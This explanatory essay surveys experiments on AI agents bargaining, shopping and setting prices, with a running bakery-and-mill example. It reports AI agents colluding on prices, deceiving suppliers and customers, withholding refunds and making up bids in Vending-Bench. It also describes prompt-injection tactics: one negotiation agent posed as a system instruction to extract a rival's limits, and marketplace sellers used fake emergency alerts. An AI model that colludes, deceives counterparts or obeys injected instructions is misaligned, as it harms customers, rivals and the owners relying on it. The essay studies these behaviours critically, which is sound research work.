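When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer did exceptionally well, largely because Qwen3-Max was a weak seller. As a seller, it tended to set its price at cost plus a margin, while Gemini-3-Pro opened with prices that would give it 82% to 92% of the surplus. For a given pair of companies, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which company's model was the seller. On the bakery's $20,000 surplus, 18 points would be worth $3,600.

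Among OpenAI's models, the more capable GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the smaller GPT-5-mini, whether it bought or sold. But capability did not reliably predict which company's model would win, so the bakery could not choose a good negotiator from general rankings alone.

Liu and colleagues found a more uniform pattern, in which every model scored higher as a seller than as a buyer. GPT-5.2's scores imply that its sellers took roughly 70% of the bargaining zone. The researchers suggest that models may have read more about selling than about buying. But Qwen was generous to buyers in the other experiment, which is evidence against a general bias toward sellers. The two experiments used different prompts and rules, and *Agentic markets* warns that such agents' performance depends strongly on details like these.

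Patience mattered too, though less than Rubinstein's theory predicts. AI buyers got 40% of the surplus when they were impatient and the theory predicted 13%, and 71% when they were patient and it predicted 91%. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on how the surplus was divided because it accounted for 90% of the variation that their main factors explained, but those factors explained only about 15% of all the variation. Chance and differences between companies' models account for some of the rest.

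An owner can also misstate its patience to its agent. When delay was costly for the seller, seven of the nine models earned the seller more if their instructions overstated its patience. But the experiment gave both agents the same figures, so the buyer's agent had no reason to doubt the seller's stated patience, whereas a real counterpart might.

### Warmth, pressure and prompt injection

In February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues held an online competition to find out which instructions make an AI agent negotiate well. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents and refined them in practice negotiations over a used lamp. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the finished agents then bargained with one another over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The competition included more than 180,000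 negotiations in total.

Warm agents, which were friendly and showed empathy for the other side, reached more deals. Dominant agents could win better terms when they reached a deal, but more often ended up without one. MIT Sloan describes one agent, "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions called for ruthless tactics. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

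Warmth can help an agent gain more overall if it leads to more closed deals, even when the agent takes a smaller share of each. For example, an agent that takes 70% of the surplus but closes only 60% of its deals gets 42% of the available surplus on average, while one that takes 50% and closes 95% gets 47.5%.

The competition does not prove that warmth caused the better results, because the people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. The overall ranking also rewarded agents for the impression they made on their counterparts, which would favour friendly agents. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has poor alternatives to a deal.

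Some successful tactics were specific to AI. Before it started to bargain, "NegoMate", the overall winner, reasoned through its goals, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. Human negotiators get the same advice, but few would prepare so thoroughly every time.

"Inject+Voss" used prompt injection. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers, from its opening offer to its final one, and promising that the answers would stay hidden. It then pressed for better terms whenever the other agent offered less than it had revealed. If the mill's agent did this to the bakery's, it could learn about the $1.10 limit and take nearly the whole bargaining zone. The tactic was among the best for claiming value, but counterparts rated the agent poorly, which lowered its place in the competition. The tactic worked on models available in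 early 2025, and newer models may resist it better.

### Deals that break the owner's limits

An early experiment found that some agents failed to stick to a budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected prices for 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had nine models bargain over a sample of 50 of them. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the estimated wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The buyer had instructions to reject any deal over budget, and the seller had instructions to reject any price below cost.

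As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in less than 5%. As sellers, the models agreed to prices below cost in 0.3% to 7.9% of cases. When the budget was higher than the retail price, some buyers paid more than that price, often after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. Other buyers kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had stated its lowest price.

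Buyers with large budgets also got discounts that were nearly nine percentage points smaller. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents bargain less hard when they have more money. But some of the gap is automatic, because a buyer that cannot afford the retail price needs a discount to stay within budget.

AI companies have since replaced these models, and later models made fewer such errors. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, the three weakest models signed contracts with an expected loss for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. Within the weakest group, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini but only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. One likely reason is that Gemini-2.5-Flash can reason through a problem before it answers. The two models that could not do this were also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effects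 of reasoning and age.

In 79% of these bad contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer's calculation is harder because the buyer has to estimate how much it will sell, while the seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

Ordinary software can prevent most such errors by checking each contract before the agent signs it, so the owner doesn't have to find out whether the law would enforce a bad deal. The bakery's system could block any price above $1.10. But it would let through a price of $1.09, which gives the bakery only 5% of the surplus.

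### A market in which people did not notice their losses

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that losses within the limits can be hard to see. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade belongings on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and made deals on Slack without asking the employees for approval.

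Anthropic ran four markets in parallel with the same employees and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Nobody carried out the deals from the other three markets, including those used to compare stronger and weaker agents, though these deals also involved real belongings and preferences.

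For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. For example, a broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People also completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Instructions mattered more in the MIT competition, perhaps because the entrants had spent time testing them.

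The employees did not seem to notice the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. They also saw their results from all four markets in the survey, without being told which model they had in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

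This is only moderate evidence that people cannot tell. A split of 17 to 11 could easily arise by chance, but with so few people, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. On the other hand, people outside an experiment usually see only one set of results, so they have even less to compare.

The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums, and had little reason to check whether they had lost a few dollars. If they were buying a car, they might look more closely at the price, and the seller might bargain harder or try the kind of trick that "Inject+Voss" used. Both models came from the same company, which has since released stronger ones, so the exact price differences are unlikely to hold for newer agents.

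### When small losses repeat over millions of deals

If a household's agent makes 200 purchases a year and pays $2.45 more each time than a better agent would, the household loses $490 a year, and a million such households lose $490 million. Buyers lost less than this in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, where using a weak model against a strong seller raised the price they paid by up to about 2%. For a household whose agent spends $10,000 a year, that would be up to about $200. Weak sellers lost more than weak buyers, and GPT-3.5 got 14% less than a strong seller for the same goods. These sums only illustrate the scale, since most shops do not haggle today.

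The losses add up because a weak agent errs in the same direction each time. Most of what it loses goes to the other side of the deal. If wealthier people and large firms can afford better agents, they would gain at the expense of everyone else.

Customers who get bad deals normally switch to another product, but only if they notice. Suppose the prices of comparable purchases vary with a standard deviation of $10. To distinguish a $2.45 gap between two agents from chance, a buyer would need to make about 130 purchases with each. A large retailer could do this in a morning, while a household making 200 purchases a year would need about 16 months. A consumer group could run the test for everyone by having different agents bargain for the same items, as Anthropic did.

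Giving everyone a better agent would remove most of the disadvantage. If both sides in Project Deal upgraded from Haiku to Opus, the two effects on price would nearly cancel, raising it by only about $0.23. Each side would have a reason to pay for the upgrade, though neither would gain much on price if both did. Stronger agents can still be worth having if they find deals that weaker ones miss. Some of the extra deals in Project Deal may have come at the expense of Haiku users, but Liang and Xu also found that more capable models captured more of the surplus.

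A buyer who can go to another seller also depends less on their agent's skill at haggling. AgenticPay scored five models on a measure that rewards quick deals and an even split, and all five scored higher with several buyers and sellers than with one of each. Researchers can study this competition in simulated markets such as Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, where agents must also find and choose their trading partners.

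## What happens when a whole market is run by agents?

Buyers in a market must find sellers before they can bargain, and they must also learn what each seller offers and choose among them. Agents could do this with far less effort than people. In experiments, agents came close to the best possible result when they had good information, but did worse with realistic information, and some of their behaviors cancelled out the benefits of easier search.

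### Trades that become worth making

Transaction costs are the effort of using a market, including learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side delivers. Ronald Coase used them in 1937 to explain why firms exist, since hiring staff can cost less than arranging each task on the market. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this effort is human labour that agents could do at very low cost. Firms might then outsource more of what they now do themselves.

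Suppose the bakery needs 1,000 kilos of rye flour, and mills' prices are spread evenly between $0.90 and $1.10 a kilo. If it asks n mills chosen at random, it can expect the cheapest to charge:

Expected lowest price = $0.90 + $0.20 ÷ (n + 1)

Each call takes a purchasing manager 15 minutes, which costs the bakery $10. The fourth call lowers the expected price from $0.95 to $0.94, which saves $10 on the order. That only covers the cost of the call, so the manager should stop there. An agent that spends 10 cents on each enquiry should ask 44 mills, and can expect a price of about $0.904. Compared with using the manager, the bakery saves about $36 on the flour and about another $36 on the search.

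Part of that gain may be money transferred from a mill to the bakery, but trades that would not otherwise happen create new value. If the bakery has spare flour worth $30 more to a café across town, but the manager would need an hour to find the café, the flour goes to waste. An agent that finds the café for $1 makes the two businesses $29 better off together.

Shahidi and colleagues think these new activities may matter more than savings on existing ones. In one of their examples, an agent could diagnose a faulty sink, find parts, choose a plumber and book a visit. An agent can also keep trying after many failures, or watch a market for longer than a person would bother to.

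They expect AI agents to catch on first where people already pay human agents, as in housing and job search. Someone who buys a home once a decade often deals with professionals who handle sales every day, and an AI agent that draws on millions of past transactions could narrow that gap in experience. There is also some sign of demand, since 46% of the employees Anthropic asked after Project Deal were willing to pay for a similar service.

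### A simulated market for meals and contractors

In October 2025, Microsoft tested how much of this value agents could capture. In its *Magentic Marketplace*, assistant agents shopped for simulated customers and service agents represented simulated businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses to ask what they offered, received proposals and paid for one.

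Microsoft measured how well each purchase served the customer with a simple formula:

Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, in a restaurant with live music. The meal is worth $22, so paying $10 for it leaves the customer $12 better off. A $9 plate in a restaurant without music leaves the customer $9 worse off. Because value is twice the average price, customers who choose at random among restaurants that serve flautas will lose money on average unless at least half of those restaurants have music.

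Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. Microsoft compared the agents' total with what customers would get from four simple rules.

| Rule for choosing among businesses with the right items | Uses prices? | Uses extras? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | No | No |
| Pick the cheapest | Yes | No |
| Pick at random among those with the right extras | No | Yes |
| Pick the cheapest with the right extras (best possible result) | Yes | Yes |

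With realistic search, agents wrote their own queries and received results in pages of ten. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still beat both rules that ignore extras, because the models could ask businesses about those extras. The agents did better when the experimenters gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. In that setup, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came very close to the best possible result.

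These agents could question a few good candidates and choose well among them, but had more trouble finding good candidates in the first place. Performance dropped more for the smaller open models when they had to search for themselves. One of them, Qwen3-14b, did badly even with perfect search. It sometimes stopped before paying, or bought from several businesses for no apparent reason.

The welfare measure counts only customers' gains. If a restaurant cuts its price by $2, the score rises by $2, although the restaurant loses the same amount. A high score therefore means that agents shopped well, but not necessarily that the whole market worked well.

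### Why more options led to worse choices

When Microsoft tested agents with 100 search results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. More results should help, because an agent can consider many more sellers than a person would. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do.

A longer list would not hurt a perfect shopper, which could ignore the extra names. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, but some of them chose poorly. Gemini-2.5-Flash messaged every business on the list and did no better. Microsoft suggests that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text an agent works from and make a poor offer more likely to arrive early.

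Agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 agents hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. For the leading models, how quickly a business replied mattered much more than its place in the search results, which made little difference.

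Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible if waiting is expensive or later offers are unlikely to be better, but it would be a mistake in the flour example. If the bakery's agent asks 44 mills and accepts whichever replies first, it pays $1.00 a kilo on average, the same as if it had asked only one. After search costs, the bakery is about $24 worse off than if the manager had made four telephone calls.

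The bias also changes sellers' incentives. A mill that notices orders follow fast replies will spend money on a faster server before it cuts its price. Its rivals then need faster servers too, and none of this makes the flour better or cheaper. Microsoft warns of this kind of race for speed. The bakery could protect itself with a few lines of ordinary software that block any payment until a deadline has passed and the agent has compared the offers.

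### Sellers who lie to agents

Microsoft also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, made up customer reviews, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others used prompt injection. In the mildest version, the restaurant told customers' agents that they must always choose it. In a stronger one, it wrote a fake emergency alert that an E. coli outbreak had closed a named rival and that the FBI was investigating other restaurants for card fraud.

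These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash resisted most of them, though the emergency alert had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent all their payments to the cheat when it used prompt injection. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were also easily swayed by the much older tricks of fake credentials and reviews.

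AI companies have since released stronger models, so these results are no longer a guide to which agent to choose. But the differences between models are still instructive. A false description takes almost no effort to write, so it can be profitable even if most agents ignore it. If one customer in ten uses a vulnerable agent, a restaurant that captures all of those customers gains a tenth of the market.

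It is hard to know whether a real market would be safer. The simulated one had no reviews or refunds, and agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so a cheat could not get a bad reputation. But the cheats could not learn either, whereas a real fraudster would keep changing the text until it worked.

### What agents did not know about their owners

Agents in the simulated market had a precise description of what their customers wanted, which real people rarely provide. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested what happens when an agent has only a short conversation to work from. Employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and negotiated swaps on an open trading floor, so that everyone could go home with a book they would enjoy.

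Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent predicted its owner's taste. The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The result is clearly better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

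This level of accuracy can spoil many swaps even if the agents bargain perfectly. Suppose two agents agree to swap books because each believes its owner will prefer the other book, and each has an independent 61% chance of being right.

| Result of the swap | Calculation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both owners prefer their new book | 0.61 × 0.61 | 37% |
| One owner gains and the other loses | 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 | 48% |
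| Both owners liked their old book better | 0.39 × 0.39 | 15% |

Real swaps may turn out better than this, because agents can hold out for books they are confident their owners will like. Still, Anthropic similarly concluded that the agents in the actual market traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants.

One run of a market can go well or badly depending on which agents meet first, so Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. But the participants were colleagues swapping unwanted books, so the experiment is a poor guide to how agents would deal with strangers who had money at stake.

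Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may not know what its owner wants. The owner may be unable to put it into words, or the agent may misunderstand what the owner says. Better models should misunderstand less, but they cannot infer a preference that the owner has never expressed and nothing else reveals.

How much this matters depends on the transaction. Shahidi and colleagues describe a participant in paid online studies who wrote that they liked games and puzzles, and refused tasks that lasted over half an hour, paid under $10 an hour or required audio recordings. A model could use these few lines to rank the available studies, and could reasonably infer that the person would not want to record video either. Selling a house is also fairly simple, because the seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale. But the buyer may care about natural light, the age of the building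 and the distance to a park, and may not realise this until after several viewings.

Sometimes an agent makes a bad purchase because it lacks only one fact. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner the same snowboard the owner already had. It had judged the owner's taste very well, but a single question would have prevented the purchase.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, places this problem in a longer history of trading rules. In this account, each new technology has changed the main obstacle to an efficient market. The obstacle was once traders' limited rationality, then speed, then control over the order of transactions, and is now how much detail participants can report about what they want.

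Aldridge also stresses that the old impossibility results still hold, and that technology changes only how much is lost because of them. One of these results, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, points to a dilemma for owners. An agent that knows more about its owner can make better choices, but it also has more information it could give away.

### What better agents would not fix

An agent with perfect information and no biases could still harm others. Shahidi and colleagues point to the job market, where applying now takes so little effort that many firms report several times as many applications as in previous years. Each applicant has good reason to send more, but employers then have more to read, and each application is worth less to its sender.

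The same thing can happen to the mills. Suppose a mill spends $2 in staff time to answer an enquiry properly. If the bakery's agent asks 44 mills instead of four, the extra 40 enquiries lower the bakery's price by about $36 and cost it $4, but they cost the mills $80. The agent has done its job well, since the bakery is about $32 better off. But even if the whole price cut reflects a more efficient mill's lower costs, the bakery and the mills together are about $48 worse off. If 5,000 bakeries do this, the mills receive 220,000 enquiries instead of 20,000.

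Part of the problem may be temporary, because this kind of congestion is worst while only one side has automated. If the mills' own agents can answer for 10 cents, the extra enquiries cost the mills only $4 and are worth sending again. Cheaper processing helps less where people compete for a fixed number of places. Employers' agents could read every application, but that wouldn't create more jobs.

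Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied how agents behave when they compete for scarce work. They created 24 simulated economies, each with six agents built on models from either OpenAI's GPT family or DeepSeek. Each agent had a stock of "energy" that fell every day and every time it used its model, and an agent that ran out was removed. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. They could also talk, vote, and give or lend one another energy.

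In the main experiment, the agents in 12 of these economies held elections. In half of the economies, the winner decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the winner had only a title and software assigned the puzzles at random. Winners with power gave themselves more of the work, and energy was distributed less equally. But their economies were better organised in two respects. There were fewer days when nobody received the work, and the longest period that any agent was shut out was shorter by 1.5 days on average.

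Zhang and Shang then changed the agents' instructions. Removing the sentence that told them to survive had little effect on how often they helped one another, and they still competed for office when the political roles had neutral names. Changing the consequences had a much larger effect. In four economies where agents could no longer run out of energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1. The agents still fought over the puzzles. They made 36 promises of access to work and kept nine, though only one of the others counted as a clear breach.

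This evidence is limited. Each change to the instructions or the consequences was tested in only four economies, and deleting one sentence is a mild test of how much instructions matter. The agents were also close to starvation. Across the 12 economies with elections, they solved 62 puzzles, which earned each economy enough energy to cover about four days of basic charges for six agents. Agents that were better at the puzzles would have had less reason to fight over energy.

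### Information, bias or incentives?

The evidence is strongest for losses from missing information. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the same models did better when they received a good shortlist, so poor search results must have caused part of the loss. The book market experiment, which used newer agents and real people, also supports this. But the missing information differed. Shoppers in the simulation knew what they wanted but not where to find it, while agents in the book market could see what was on offer but did not know their owners well enough. A better search engine would provide only the missing information about sellers.

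The most dramatic losses, such as the 65.4% fall in welfare with Claude Sonnet 4, came from the agents' own biases. These losses are also the most likely to shrink, since newer models may compare offers more carefully and simple software can force an agent to wait for more offers. The 2025 results don't show how much of the bias towards first offers remains in current agents. Anyone planning to use an agent could easily test for this bias by sending it identical offers in different orders, then making the last offer better.

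Losses from incentives are the hardest to estimate from these experiments. Microsoft attributes the losses in its market to agents' mistakes, but its businesses had no chance to learn that speed or deception was profitable. In a market that runs for months, sellers could learn this and exploit the agents' biases. They could also learn that they all earn more when none of them cuts prices.

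## Can competing agents collude without being told to?

Sellers all earn more if none of them cuts prices, but each can gain at the others' expense by charging slightly less. In experiments, agents built on language models have often kept prices high even though nobody told them to collude. Some agreed on minimum prices in private messages, while others only watched what their rivals charged.

### Why one round of competition drives prices down to cost

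The standard model of price competition goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. In this model, several firms sell the same product and set their prices at the same time, and buyers choose the cheapest.

Suppose three mills can each make flour for $0.90 a kilo, and the bakeries nearby need 300,000 kilos a month and will pay up to $1.10. If all three mills charge $1.10, each sells 100,000 kilos and earns $20,000. A mill that charges $1.09 instead sells all 300,000 kilos and earns $57,000. The other two then have the same reason to charge $1.08, and the undercutting continues until the price falls to about $0.90. The same would happen with only two mills.

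Prices usually stay above cost even when firms compete, because products differ or no firm can supply everyone. Economists therefore test for collusion by comparing prices with those that one round of competition would produce in the same market, rather than with cost.

### When a cartel can last

A mill that expects to sell flour again next month has to consider how its rivals will respond. Suppose all the mills charge the high price until one of them cuts it, after which they all charge $0.90 forever. Let n be the number of equal mills and P their combined monthly profit at the high price. Let w be each mill's discount factor, the weight it gives to next month's profit.

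Value of keeping the high price = (P ÷ n) × (1 + w + w² + …) = P ÷ [n × (1 − w)]

Value of undercutting slightly = P this month and nothing afterwards

Keeping the price is at least as good as undercutting if n × (1 − w) is no more than 1, which gives the condition for a lasting cartel:

w ≥ 1 − 1/n

The weight must be at least 2/3 for three mills and 7/8 for eight. Larger cartels are harder to sustain because each member gets a smaller share of the cartel's profits, while a member that undercuts can still take the whole market.

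Frequent price changes make the condition easier to meet, because a mill that undercuts has less time to profit before the others respond. If money loses value at 10% a year, a dollar received a year from now is worth about 91 cents today, and one received tomorrow is worth almost a full dollar.

| How often mills change prices | Weight on the next round's profit | Largest cartel that can last |
|---|---|---|
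| Once a year | 0.909 | 11 mills |
| Once a month | 0.992 | 126 mills |
| Once a day | 0.9997 | 3,830 mills |

These figures assume that everyone sees a price cut before the next round. If the rivals need T rounds to notice, the undercutting mill collects the whole profit for T rounds, and the condition becomes w^T ≥ 1 − 1/n. Changing prices every minute therefore does little to sustain a cartel if its members discover secret discounts only at the end of the year.

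Meeting the condition makes a cartel possible but not inevitable, since charging $0.90 in every round is also an equilibrium. Three mills would meet it even if they set prices once a year, so impatience rarely keeps a small group of firms competing. It is harder for them to settle on a price without talking, and to trust one another to keep it. Human cartels usually solve both problems by meeting in secret.

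### Learning programs and early language models

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs could learn to collude without communicating. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and the actions were 15 possible prices. Each program usually chose the price with the best score but sometimes tried another at random. It then used the profit it earned to update its scores.

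Two such programs sold similar but not identical products that each cost 1 to make. Competing for a single round, two firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. In a typical setting, the programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which is what two firms would earn if both charged about 1.77.

Calvano and colleagues then tested whether the threat of punishment kept prices up. Once the programs had stopped learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response in the next round, and both prices climbed back over several more rounds. The first program usually lost more in the price war than it had gained from its cut.

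A cartel is easier to sustain in this market than in the flour example, because a seller that undercuts wins only some of its rival's customers. Under the study's demand formula, for every 100 potential customers, each firm earns 33.7 per round at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts as profitably as possible earns 41.2 for one round, then 22.3 per round once both firms compete. The required weight is therefore (41.2 − 33.7) ÷ (41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4, compared with 0.5 for two sellers of identical goods.

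Critics doubted that firms would ever use such programs. In the typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or more than 2,300 years if they changed prices once a day. Competitors could also exploit them easily.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models have no such learning period. In their experiment, pairs of GPT-4 agents operated in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw its own costs, sales and profits, both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was an AI system, and the agents could not exchange messages.

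The researchers told every agent that its top priority was the firm's long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated this point, while the other added that a price below the competitor's would usually sell more. They ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and total profits close to a monopolist's. In some runs the agents charged more than a monopolist would.

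The extra phrase did not tell the agents anything new, since agents with the first version also said, when asked, that undercutting usually increases sales. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to, so an owner could push prices up or down without meaning to.

Fish and colleagues searched the notes for signs that the agents feared retaliation. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 (under 0.3%) mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then restarted the simulations from an early round, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence such as a warning against constant undercutting. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which is evidence that the notes influenced their decisions. But so few of the original sentences mentioned price wars that fear of them is probably only part of the explanation.

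The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, and to keep them lower for several rounds. This is weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano's forced price cuts, because an ordinary competitor in this market would also cut its price in response to a cheaper rival.

An August 2026 version of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting as with GPT-4, which is now an old model. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when demand varied randomly, when one firm's product was more popular, and when the firms used different pricing agents.

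### Private messages and public prices

Anthropic ran a test with more sellers in August 2026. Between three and eight agents played a Bertrand game with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

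Dividing up customers can be as profitable as fixing prices, since each seller then has a small monopoly. Language-model agents did this in an earlier simulation, reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which firms chose how much of each of several goods to sell.

When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching alone would not prove it, because three identical mills that compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, close to $0.90. Establishing collusion requires knowing how far the matched prices were above the competitive level, which Anthropic does not report. It also does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the experiment shows that current agents can form cartels quickly but not how often they do.

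The agents' similarity may have helped them collude. Anthropic links the collusion to correlated behaviour, but its agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma all defected at the same time, so similarity does not always lead to cooperation.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, is a longer and less structured task in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and deal with complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers. Their instructions do not mention collusion, but telling them to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance hardly discourages it.

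Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels, although it paid every refund it owed customers and quoted real prices to its suppliers. An agent that deals honestly with customers and suppliers in these ways can therefore still help to overcharge customers.

According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided acts that others could easily detect rather than those that did the most harm. Another possible explanation is that fraud is more clearly a crime than an understanding about soft drink prices. Fable 5 also wrote that its customers were part of a simulation, and it is unclear whether it would behave better if it believed real people were paying.

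Some agents proposed a cartel to cheat their rivals. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

If every customer chose the cheapest machine, Sol would earn 64 cents on each bottle sold there by undercutting the others by a cent, instead of 65 cents on a third of them. The three mills face the same temptation. A cartel of three should be able to resist it if its members expect to compete for long enough, but an agent that expects everyone's stock to be gone in two days has little future profit to lose.

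Opus 5 was no more reliable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke truces, made up supplier bids and ignored refunds. Customers benefit when sellers break a price truce, but they lose money when a seller withholds refunds.

In the most recent test, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that they did not collude, though all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $14,428 when it ran a business alone. Four games with one combination of models cannot show that the problem has gone away, but they do count against the idea that more capable agents will always form a cartel.

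### How training changed the behaviour

Anthropic has partly explained why its models behaved so differently. Opus 4.7 had extra training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models had formed cartels, lied to customers about refunds, and pressured a rival by exploiting its dependence on them for stock. Andon Labs found no such deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8. The model still joined price cartels, but less often.

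Along with this improvement, Opus 4.8 fell for more scams, negotiated worse deals and made less money than its recent predecessors. Owners who judge their agents by profit would have had a reason to keep using an older model.

The comparison suggests that training influences how agents treat rivals and customers, but it does not isolate training's effect on cartels. Anthropic's explanation refers to dishonesty in general, and the two models also differed in other ways. Collusion may not depend on dishonesty, since a cartel works best when its members keep their promises to each other.

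General safety tests may also miss how a model behaves when it competes for money. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the model as the company's most aligned so far on its automated behavioural audit. Reports of the broken truces and unpaid refunds appeared within days.

### Do these results carry over to real markets?

These markets are arguably too simple. Most have two to eight sellers with the same costs, every seller sees every price at once, and no new competitor can enter. Real firms differ in costs, customers and software, which makes it harder to find a price that suits them all.

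The experiments address part of this objection. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the firms had different agents and unequal demand. The Arena is more complicated than a Bertrand game, and cartels formed there too, though some soon broke down. But these are all simulations, and the better test is what happened when real firms adopted pricing software.

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues, examined petrol stations in Germany, where advanced pricing software became widely available around 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began changing prices more often and responding to rivals faster.

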